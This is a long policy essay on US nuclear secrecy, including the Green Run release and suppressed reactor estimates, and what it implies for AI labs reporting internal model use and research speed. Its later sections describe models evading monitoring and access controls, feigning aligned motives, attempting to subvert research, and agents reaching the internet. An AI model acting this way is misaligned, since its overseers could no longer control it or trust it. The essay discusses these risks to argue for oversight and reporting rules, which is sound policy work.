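After the Soviet test, US intelligence wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union could make. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases, and the Air Force wanted to find out how far away its instruments could detect them. On 25 October 1949, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which then ran Hanford, agreed to release a large amount of radioactive gas on purpose.

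They carried out the test, known as the Green Run, on the night of 2–3 December. Workers normally let used reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract plutonium, which gave most of the iodine-131 time to decay. This time they waited only 16 days and left off the equipment that removed about 90% of the iodine from the exhaust. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the chimney. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released about 20 curies of iodine-131.)

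The weather was worse than the plan required, and the gas lingered near the plant for several days. Surveyors found up to 400 times the limit then in force for permanent contamination of vegetation, and up to about 80 times the corresponding limit in animal thyroids, where iodine collects. Nobody warned the neighbours, who might otherwise have stayed indoors or changed what they ate. The planners did not yet know that children would take in iodine mainly through milk.

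Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, could object only afterwards. He judged the risk to staff negligible but wrote that his radiation safety divisions would resist a repeat. Jack Healy, the specialist who gave the order to proceed, later said that Parker would have objected strongly in advance had he known about the milk. The small group of planners lacked some of the relevant knowledge, and secrecy prevented anyone else from supplying it, although in this case nobody yet understood the milk problem.

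GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the Commission issued a report on the test in May 1950 and kept all of it secret for almost four decades. The public learned of the radioactive release in 1986 from historical documents that citizens' groups had requested. According to the campaign group WISE, the government disclosed most of the report in 1989, after a Freedom of Information Act request, and more of it in 1991.

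ACHRE considered the health effects of the Green Run quite limited. The Green Run was also a small part of the contamination that Hanford hid. Hanford's ordinary operations had released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1947. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as a government livestock expert so that he could measure radioactivity in farm animals without telling the farmers why.

Secrecy about the purpose of the Green Run was reasonable, because the Soviet Union might have used the information to hide its plants. But ACHRE points out that an activity's purpose, its technical methods and its danger to people are separate secrets. The government had often announced atomic bomb tests in advance without revealing the bombs' designs. ACHRE could not determine whether a similar warning would have been safe at Hanford. It also found little sign that the Green Run had been useful, since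 the Air Force's secret histories of atomic intelligence do not mention it.

The Army's tests of radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material, show how expert review could work without public disclosure. In 65 tests from 1949 to 1952, the Army spread about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over parts of the Utah desert. A panel of outside experts reviewed the safety of the tests and raised sensible concerns about dust. Its chairman, Joseph Hamilton, strongly supported the weapons, though ACHRE concluded that the panel as a whole acted responsibly. Hamilton proposed announcing the tests, partly because uranium prospectors with Geiger counters might find the site. Defence officials refused, and the public remained largely unaware of the programme until 1993.

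The lasting harm from nuclear secrecy was a loss of public trust. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) predicted that many people near Hanford would not believe a federally funded study of their thyroid disease, whatever it found. The study, completed in 2002, found no link between estimated radiation dose and disease. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgement that secrecy, and the government's later failure to deal honestly with the public, had probably done more damage than the radiation.

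### A reactor study that the Commission did not publish

In 1957 the Commission published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident its authors could plausibly imagine at a large nuclear plant. The study estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Opponents of nuclear power quoted these figures for years. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, hoping for better numbers. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls the request "a major mistake".

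The numbers got worse because the newer reactors were larger and contained more radioactive material. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new estimates as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The Commission also paid a contractor to estimate how likely such an accident was. From very limited data, the contractor concluded that it would happen no more than once in 500 years of operating one reactor. A country with 1,000 reactors might then have as many as

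1,000 / 500 = 2

major accidents every year.

The Commission did not publish the update. In 1965 it told the Joint Committee that damage from an accident could be substantially greater than the 1957 study had estimated, but it did not give the new figures. That same year, Congress voted without those figures to extend the law that limited the nuclear industry's liability. The law capped compensation for one accident at $560 million, about 3% of the property damage estimated in the update.

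The Brookhaven National Laboratory scientists who did the work, the Commission's staff and the Joint Committee could all have pressed for publication. Ford, a critic of nuclear power at the Union of Concerned Scientists, later accused senior officials of pressuring people who had written alarming safety reports to keep quiet. According to WISE, his organisation obtained the update through a Freedom of Information Act request in 1973, eight years after the work was done.

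The Commission reasonably objected on scientific grounds that the study described a terrible accident without a sound estimate of how likely it was. Readers could easily have taken 45,000 deaths as a forecast, but the Commission could have published the figures with that warning. The study contained no weapons secrets, and the Commission kept it hidden without using the Restricted Data rules, by not publishing a document that few outsiders knew existed. It later paid for a much larger study of accident probabilities, which came out in 1975. In the decade before that, utilities had ordered most of the reactors that the United States would build.

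### Did secrecy slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

The best argument for nuclear secrecy is that it kept dangerous knowledge from other countries. Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today. Secrecy probably helped. But the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, American promises to defend allies, and the enormous cost of producing weapons material also held the number down, and nobody can cleanly separate these effects.

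The system failed early to keep secrets from the Soviet Union, its main target. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed information on the plutonium bomb. By common estimates, spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two. Compartmentalization did little to stop Fuchs because he had clearance and needed the information for his work, but the same rules kept Congress and the public uninformed.

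An American experiment in the 1960s also suggested that secrecy did little to stop others from designing a bomb. Officials at the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few recent physics PhDs with no access to secret nuclear data to design a working atomic bomb, and they had a credible design within about three years. But a country building a bomb must also obtain enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is much harder than producing a design.

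Secrets about producing bomb material were probably more valuable. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the type of uranium used in bombs. The Commission feared the centrifuge would lead to small, cheap plants that a country could easily hide, so it put private centrifuge research under security controls. It moved to cut off private access in 1964, according to Hewlett's account for the House Committee on Government Operations.

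The fear that centrifuge technology would spread was justified, but one country's controls can do little once foreign companies have the same technology. European companies had already done much of the important research, and in the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. He later helped supply Iran, Libya and North Korea. The stolen designs saved Pakistan a lot of work, which is good evidence that protecting such information is worthwhile.

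This evidence supports strict protection for a narrow set of technical information, especially on how to produce bomb material. It hardly supports the secrecy in three of the four cases. Knowing whether patients had consented, how many people had died in a reactor accident, or that there was a debate about the hydrogen bomb would not have helped another country enrich uranium. The Green Run is harder to judge because the release and its intelligence purpose were so closely connected.

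### What the Joint Committee achieved from inside

Some of the Joint Committee's successes were possible only because its members could see secrets. In late 1960 a group of members toured bases in Europe and found very weakly protected American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft. They reported this to Kennedy early in 1961, and in June 1962 he ordered locks for the weapons in Europe so that nobody could use one without a code. Reporting the problem publicly would have told thieves where to go while the weapons were still vulnerable.

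The committee could also make information public. In 1957 and 1959 it held public hearings on fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests. Scientists who disagreed with the Commission's reassuring statements testified alongside those who supported them, and the published record gave journalists and other scientists a lot of material. Cleared legislators helped the public most when they chose to disclose what they had learned.

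Many members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy served for years, became experts and wanted nuclear energy to succeed, so they had less reason to disclose problems with policies they supported. The committee pushed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and commercial reactors, often harder than the Atomic Energy Commission did. Its right to be "fully and currently informed" did not ensure that it would question what it learned, and no rival committee had the same access.

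Congress gradually dismantled the system but kept the law on Restricted Data. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, mainly because critics no longer accepted that one agency should both promote and regulate the same industry. In January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over research and weapons. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among several committees.

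### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He thought secrecy protected the weapons industry from democratic debate. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes him as one of several "secret seekers" who hoped to weaken the nuclear complex by exposing its secrets.

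The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even though Morland had worked it out himself. It asked a federal court to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren did so on 26 March. He thought a later court could correct the violation of the magazine's freedom of speech if he wrongly blocked the article, but he feared that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

Events outside the courtroom then undermined the government's case. A researcher found reports with sensitive weapons information on open shelves in the Los Alamos library. On 16 September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur expert, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the government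 can make a private person's ideas secret.

The following year the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted a law review article that argued against the government's reading. Congress had never clearly considered a ban on publication, and the definition of Restricted Data covers harmless and useful information as well as dangerous secrets. A literal reading of the definition might let a court block an article on an arms control treaty. This objection is persuasive, but it does not prove that Morland's article was safe. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of his article, but any country that tried would first have needed a working atomic bomb and a supply of material.

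Officials still have the power they claimed in 1979. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001.

### Openness in 1993 and the Moynihan Commission

The Energy Department, which had inherited the weapons programme, began to release much more information after the Cold War. On 7 December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary revealed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests, released figures on plutonium production and promised to investigate the radiation experiments. The department also had practical reasons for openness. According to its guidance, inspectors could not check arms control agreements at nuclear sites unless officials declassified some information about the sites.

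More disclosure did not quickly restore confidence. *Responsible Openness*, a report by the department's own advisory board, SEAB, said that decades of secrecy had created suspicion and that continuing failures to provide complete and timely information were making it worse. Congress, meanwhile, worried that agencies were releasing too much. In 1998 it ordered a new review of the records they were releasing, because some old files might still contain weapons data.

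The broadest examination came from the bipartisan Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, which issued a unanimous report in 1997. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as "a form of government regulation". People can read an ordinary regulation, challenge it and ask what it costs. Secrecy restricts what they may know rather than what they may do, and they often cannot find out that a restriction exists. Officials therefore rarely face complaints for classifying too much, but they may lose their jobs for releasing the wrong page.

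The Moynihan Commission estimated that the government classified information 3.6 million times in 1995 and still held over 1.5 billion secret pages more than 25 years old. The commission proposed a law that would require officials to weigh the benefit of disclosure against the need for protection, and to leave information public if they had significant doubts about that need. Most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency could justify keeping them. The law would also state that it gave no authority to withhold information from Congress.

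The Moynihan Commission described a system in which officials decided what was secret, and named nuclear information as the exception because a law already covered it. The plutonium reports are a reason to doubt that a law alone would have solved the problem. The 1946 Act allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to publish anything that would not harm national security, but its officials kept the reports secret to avoid lawsuits, and no outsider could check their reasons. Rules on who reviews a secret, and when, would have mattered as much as how the law defined one.

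Congress did not pass the law the Moynihan Commission proposed, but President Obama created a national declassification centre, another of the commission's proposals, by executive order in 2009. Ordinary classified records now generally become public after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. Restricted Data has no such deadline, so a document from 1946 can stay secret until an official decides to release it.

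## What carries over from nuclear secrecy to AI labs?

People usually compare AI to nuclear weapons to make a point about its power. CIA director John Ratcliffe likened the most capable models to digital nuclear weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Russian news report *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026). For disclosure, the comparison that matters is narrower, between how the Atomic Energy Commission kept information from outsiders and how AI labs do. The nuclear record is a much better guide to how confidential oversight fails than to what labs can safely publish. It is a poor guide to publication because most of what outsiders want to know about AI research is far less dangerous than a bomb design.

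### How writers use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews research that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that nuclear models seem to dominate proposals on global catastrophic risk and international security, and that critics often object that the two fields are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-specific rules. This objection is fair when applied to a global AI agency, but weaker against a domestic reporting rule.

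Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misguiding American AI policy, but accepts one parallel. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Company heads are just as free to decide how models are used internally, and outsiders may not know they have made a decision.

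Others draw different policies from the same history. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recalls physicists who wanted to hide their fission results from Nazi Germany, and warns that China will get the labs' secrets unless they are much better protected. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the handling of nuclear materials as a reason to station federal examiners inside the labs, with full access to models and facilities. The two proposals are compatible, and together they would look a lot like the system of 1946, with tight security and a small group of trusted officials on the inside. Under the framework, the scale of hazards would be published, but there is no provision for the examiners to publish their findings.

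### Where the comparison breaks down

Criminal law backs nuclear secrecy. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that people can go to prison for passing on Restricted Data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States. An AI lab keeps its research private through trade secrets, employment contracts and its own choice. It could choose to publish its figures, and a legislature can require a report by passing an ordinary law. Contracts can still discourage people from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that departing employees risked losing vested equity if they criticised the company.

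Private secrecy is easier to end than nuclear secrecy, but harder to investigate afterwards. The plutonium injections and the Green Run became public because federal agencies had kept the records, and because reporters, citizens' groups and a presidential committee eventually obtained them. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents, does not apply to companies. A lab may also delete its logs after a few months unless a law or court order requires it to keep them. California's lawsuit may reveal some of OpenAI's records, but the suit followed an attack that another company had already made public.

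The information also differs. A weapon design helps anyone with the material to build the weapon, while the statement that a lab's research now goes twice as fast contains no code, weights or training methods. Rivals can still learn from it that automation works, which may persuade them to spend more on it. Similarly, *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* points out that the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project, revealed the scale of the American effort to the Soviet Union. But OpenAI and Anthropic already choose to publish figures on their automation, so they evidently consider the risk of informing rivals acceptable.

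Labs hold some information closer to a weapon design, such as a model's weights or a method of breaking encryption. Even then, a lab can warn about a danger without revealing the technical method. For example, it can report that its agents reached the internet without explaining how to repeat it.

Finally, the Atomic Energy Commission ran the country's only nuclear weapons programme, so one congressional committee could in principle see all of it. AI research is spread over several rival companies. This helps outsiders in some ways, because employees change jobs and customers can test whatever the companies release. But competition also gives each lab a commercial reason for secrecy that the Commission never had, and a candid report from Anthropic shows very little about xAI.

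### What labs and the Commission have in common

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. A lab has a similar conflict when it decides whether a new model is safe enough for its own researchers to use. The lab's conflict is probably worse, because its income depends on staying ahead of its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). That would at least follow the reformed system, in which the regulator no longer promotes the industry.

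Few people know what is going on inside a lab, sometimes fewer than its managers think. For example, the leaders who handled OpenAI's security response did not know about the agents' message board, though another team had noticed it. The wartime bomb project deliberately compartmentalized what people knew, and a fast-growing company can end up doing something similar by accident.

There is less evidence that AI labs use security as a cover for embarrassment. The Commission's files contain memos in which officials withheld reports to avoid lawsuits, and no comparable memo from an AI company has become public. Anthropic may have had good reasons for redacting METR's evidence on its research speed, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for not disclosing many of the incidents counted in California's lawsuit. But outsiders cannot tell whether the reasons were good, just as they could not for decades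 with the plutonium reports.

### When a confidential report leads to oversight

The three state laws rely on confidential summaries, so the most useful lesson from the nuclear record is when secret reports help. The record suggests that they help only if their readers are independent of the programme, expert enough to notice what is missing, and able either to act or to publish.

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had expertise, but they could neither stop the programme nor take their case to the public. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more power but used it unevenly. A report by its members led to locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, but in 1965 the committee did not insist on seeing the new estimates of reactor damage before Congress extended the cap on the industry's liability.

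The committee's motives probably explain the difference. Locks made the weapons programme safer without embarrassing it, while the damage estimates threatened an industry that the committee wanted to build. A reader who shares the programme's goals may therefore handle easily fixed problems well enough, but not embarrassing ones. These cases are not a fair sample, because some successes may still be secret. But reporting laws are mainly needed for the embarrassing cases, so the reader's independence matters a lot.

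The two offices most likely to read reports from AI labs today have different weaknesses.

| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977 | California's Office of Emergency Services | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 18 legislators, many with long experience, and a cleared staff | Emergency managers; SB 53 does not require it to hire AI specialists | Technical staff who test models |
| What it receives | The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed" | Summaries that the companies write, and incident reports | Whatever companies agree to provide |
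| Power to act | Handled nuclear legislation for both chambers | Can pass on some reports; only the attorney general can seek penalties | Can advise, but has no power of its own to stop a model's use |
| Independence | Separate from the Commission, but eager for nuclear energy to succeed | Answers to the governor; no role in promoting AI | Part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry |
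| Right to publish | Could hold public hearings, but not reveal Restricted Data | Anonymised incident report each year from 2027; nothing on internal-use summaries | Publishes some evaluations, with no duty to do so |

California's Office has no stake in the industry, but it may not understand the reports it receives. CAISI should understand them far better, but its independence is doubtful because the Commerce Department, when it gave the centre its present name in June 2025, told the staff both to test models for security risks and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. New York's new office might do better than either if it hires well, since the companies must fund it and it can consider additional requirements.

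OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving CAISI a basis in law, secure funding, competitive pay and access to classified computers. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend changes, but could not block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. A draft House bill would also give CAISI a basis in law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

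A company can be expected to prefer a regulator without a veto. Still, the plan would require developers to publish the findings of these evaluations and say how they responded, and publicity can partly make up for the regulator's lack of power. Internal use would not get the same protection. Outside assessors would examine "highly capable internal deployments" and progress towards recursive self-improvement, but their findings would go to CAISI, which would use them to advise policymakers. CAISI could not stop a dangerous internal project, and the plan would not require it to tell the public about one.

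Congress could itself read the labs' disclosures and use its power to act on them. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, calls for a joint committee to address automated AI research. The history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a reason to choose members who do not all want the same outcome.

### Could reporting lead to classified research?

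AI research has already come close to nuclear-style secrecy in one field. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The NSA breaks codes for American intelligence and also helps to protect American communications. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work and that the secret held for months.

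According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic has held off since October and Google stopped in November. The NSA is now considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and demanding a first look at any significant findings. It is unclear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

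The NSA meets most of the conditions for a useful reader. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities. It got the labs to act, and on 2 December it joined technology companies in warning the public that some important encryption was weaker than people had believed. VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking". Delaying publication is easy to defend when publishing early could help attackers.

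The NSA's independence is open to question, because an agency that spies on foreign communications can benefit from a weakness that everyone else needs to fix. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said of the agency that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield" in charge (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

Altman defended the government's role on a podcast, saying that encryption is something of a special case and that officials are right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies can do the same research. The pause has delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one source in Geo News, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

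Soghoian's view has a precedent. *Restricting dangerous research* describes how American export rules once treated encryption software as a munition, which would have kept a law professor, Peter Junger, from admitting foreign students to his class. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. The article concludes that one country can hardly stop research from spreading, though it cautions that AI in 2025 differs from cryptography then. For example, training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which a government can control in addition to ideas. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is more favorable to classification. It suggests that a lawful classification scheme could keep sensitive AI research away from rogue actors even when the work happens outside government.

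No American law makes AI research secret from the moment it is created. Ordinary classification, under a 2009 executive order, applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and a company that sends officials a copy of its figures does not obviously give the government control of them. The Atomic Energy Act reaches further, but only for nuclear information, so it would not cover a report that agents now lead a quarter of a lab's research. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model might break the law by explaining how to build a bomb, and that the weights of an openly available model could be "born secret" if people can extract such information from them. They also question whether restricting information still makes sense once ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets.

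A more likely danger is that the government will keep its own part in the process secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, the administration drew up a voluntary framework that gives officials a 30-day preview of frontier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework's tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House had still not published it in mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* on a lawsuit against federal agencies over the secrecy.

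VandeHei likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If labs had to send figures on research speed into such a system, the figures might stay unclassified while the government classified its analysis of them and any decision based on that analysis. A reporting law could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to publish an unclassified version on a fixed date. Reports to the states have an accidental advantage because state agencies cannot classify them under the federal rules.

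### Declaring a nuclear plant before building it

International nuclear inspection offers a more encouraging lesson, about when a report should be due. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian plants to weapons. Inspectors need a plant's design in advance to work out where someone might remove material and where to put cameras and seals. Code 3.1, a clause in the detailed arrangements attached to each country's inspection agreement, sets the deadline for providing the design.

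The original 1976 version of the rule normally required a country to send the IAEA a plant's design no later than 180 days before the plant first received nuclear material. An enrichment plant takes years to build, so a government could nearly finish one in secret without breaking the rule. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large hidden weapons programme in Iraq. In 1992 the IAEA's governing board asked countries to provide design information as soon as they decide to build a plant or authorise its construction.

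Iran accepted the new version in February 2003, a few months after an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to the 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that a country cannot change these arrangements on its own. In September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran argued that it was well ahead of the 180-day deadline, but the IAEA held that Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it. Iran agreed to apply the new version under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped again in February 2021.

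Like the 180-day rule, a disclosure rule tied to an AI model's release brings in outsiders too late, after the important decisions have been made and when the company has strong reasons to resist changes. A rule like the 1992 one would require a lab to give notice when it decides to start a very large training run or to let a new model work on the lab's research. The EU's notice requirement for models with systemic risk already comes close to covering the training runs, at least for models that a company plans to sell in Europe.

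The Iranian dispute also shows the risk of letting the reporting party choose its own deadline. California lets labs set the deadlines for their internal-use summaries, while New York and Illinois take the safer approach of requiring the regulator's agreement.

Early declaration is harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear sites. Western intelligence agencies had been watching Fordow before Iran declared it, and a tunnel into a mountain is hard to hide from satellites. A lab may only need to change permissions on a server to start using a model internally. Labs also make many small decisions about a model, and a system that begins as a coding assistant can gradually take over experiments.

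Draft UK government regulations (2026) would require an operator that repurposes a nuclear plant to declare the preliminary design as soon as it decides on the change, the final design at least 200 days before work starts, and later the plant as built. A 200-day notice period would make no sense for AI, since Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks. But a brief notice at the time of the decision, followed by a fuller report and a correction once the model is in use, would suit a lab that does not yet know exactly what its new model will do.

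## What should a report contain, who should get it, and who can check it?

A law can require a short notice when a lab starts using a new model and a fuller report some weeks later, but someone still has to decide what goes into the report. Three groups of researchers published detailed designs in 2026. All three would give outsiders far more information about internal use than the law now requires, but they do less to establish how fast a lab's research is going. Checking is even harder, and METR could run the best check so far, in early 2026, only because the companies agreed.

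### Three designs

Charnock and colleagues would cover any model that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. They ask about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A lab would report, for example, whether its agents usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and roughly how many employees can use its internal models.

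They recognise that the full set is a lot of work, so they put four questions first:

- Which worrying kinds of behaviour does the lab monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training pipeline (the code and data that produce new models) does a human expert review, and how?

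Charnock and colleagues chose these partly because labs already collect or publish much of the information. This makes the list realistic, but also rather easy on the labs. A company could answer the first three in general terms, and only the fourth calls for a number. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each model had been in internal use, but gave that a lower priority. That seems a mistake, because a start date takes almost no effort to report and shows how long a model has had to influence its successors.

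Delaney and colleagues want a lab to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The safety case covers two threats: a model that does harm on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each threat, the lab considers means (the ability to do harm without getting caught), motive and opportunity.

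As models improve, it will become harder to argue that they lack the means to do harm. Arguments that a model lacks the opportunity depend on access controls and monitoring, which a more capable model may learn to get around. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run. Motive is hard to measure, though, because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims. One source of evidence is a "honeypot" test, which gives the model what looks like an unwatched chance to act against the developer.

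A lab would only have to show that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI already poses. This comparison helps isolate the effect of internal use. It also means the acceptable level of risk rises whenever public models become more dangerous.

Delaney and colleagues also say that a lab's report should present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why it leaves out any of the recommended evidence. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether the lab left out a test because it was uninformative or because the result was embarrassing.

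The third design measures automation itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and discusses how feasible and commercially sensitive each one is. Some track how much research AI does. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by giving them more time and better monitoring tools.

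One of the simplest metrics is the share of research spending that goes on computing:

computing costs for research / total research spending × 100.

Computing's share of spending should rise as AI takes over work from paid staff, but it also rises for other reasons. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, so the share is 75%. If chip prices go up by half and nothing else changes, the lab spends $9 billion out of $11 billion on computing, or 82%, without having automated anything. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together for this reason. For example, AI taking part in more of a lab's major decisions while its work contains more defects is much more worrying than either change alone.

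### Where the designs agree

All three groups want to know which research tasks AI does, what it may do without approval, how much of its work people review, and when it has tried to get around the rules. All three would also keep some details from the public. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delaney and colleagues take several metrics from Chan and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues cite both.

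The two proposals are also close on timing. Charnock and colleagues want a report after every significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Delaney and colleagues define the trigger more precisely. If a change undermines the existing safety case, the lab would have 14 days to file a new one, or a shorter update if only part of the argument has failed. For example, letting agents start large training runs would give them more opportunity to do harm, so the lab would have to file an update within 14 days. If the lab gave them one minor new tool, it could wait until the quarterly report to disclose the change.

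Charnock and colleagues would also have a lab report any new privileged use, even if it thinks the old safety case still covers it. Otherwise a model could take over rating its successor's answers, and the lab would not have to tell outsiders if it considered this safe.

### A report on risk can leave out speed

AISI gives two reasons why outsiders need evidence about automated research. First, AI progress could become too fast for people to keep up with measuring what models can do and testing safeguards. Second, as AI does more of the work, each generation of models shapes the next one more. To assess the second concern, outsiders need information about tasks and oversight, which all three designs would provide. To assess the first, they also need a figure for how fast progress is.

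A lab could file an excellent risk report without saying how much AI has sped up its research. Suppose a new internal model doubles the pace of research, behaves well in tests, and is monitored effectively. The lab can truthfully answer all four of Charnock and colleagues' priority questions without mentioning the doubling. Under Delaney and colleagues' design, measures of the model's contribution to research are evidence of its means to do harm. The lab could conclude that the model has the means but lacks the motive and opportunity, and that the risk is acceptable. That conclusion might well be correct, but a government that had planned on two years to prepare would not know that it had only one year.

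Chan and colleagues come closest to measuring speed with compute efficiency, which tracks how much computing a lab needs to reach a fixed score on a test. If it needs half as much as a year ago, efficiency has doubled. Comparing two years then gives the pace. Suppose efficiency doubled last year and quadrupled this year. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so progress on this measure was twice as fast:

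log 4 / log 2 = 2.

The measure has several weaknesses. Some improvements only help in very large training runs, so a lab that buys more chips may seem to have had better ideas. It can also become much cheaper to reach a score of 50% while the best achievable score stays at 75%. And the result can depend on the choice of test. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, noted that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks did not yet show a speed-up. A lab should therefore have to name its tests in advance and keep using them, adding a few as the old ones become too easy.

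Chan and colleagues recommend four metrics for confidential reports to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of computing, and computing's share of spending. They do not include compute efficiency. All four metrics would help explain a speed-up, but none measures one directly.

IFP wants Congress to require labs to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research, but would leave sharing figures on capabilities and automation voluntary. Yet it also argues that the public interest in each company's automation is extraordinary and outweighs commercial sensitivity. That argument supports a legal duty to share those figures at least as well as it supports a voluntary norm.

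The two kinds of report also need different triggers. A risk report should follow a change in the model or its permissions, because the old safety case may no longer hold. A speed report should come at regular intervals and use the same measure each time, so that readers can follow the trend. If a lab reported its speed only after changes it considered significant, readers could not easily compare the figures.

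### Which figures to publish

The best indicators for a regulator are not always suitable for publication, and most can be manipulated. Four of them cover most of what outsiders need.

| Indicator | What it helps to show | How a lab could flatter the figure | Sensitivity | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing used by internal agents | How much work the lab gives to AI | Count agents' work as "testing" or "training" | High | Regulator; a broad range for the public |
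| Share of training-code changes that a person reviews | Whether oversight keeps up | Count a quick glance as a review | Low for the share, higher for the defects found | Public for the share; regulator for defects |
| Length of unsupervised runs | How much could go wrong before anyone looks | Report the median, or count a single click as supervision | Moderate | Public for a summary; regulator for details |
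| Measured research speed | How much time others have to prepare | Choose a favourable test | Low to moderate | Public |

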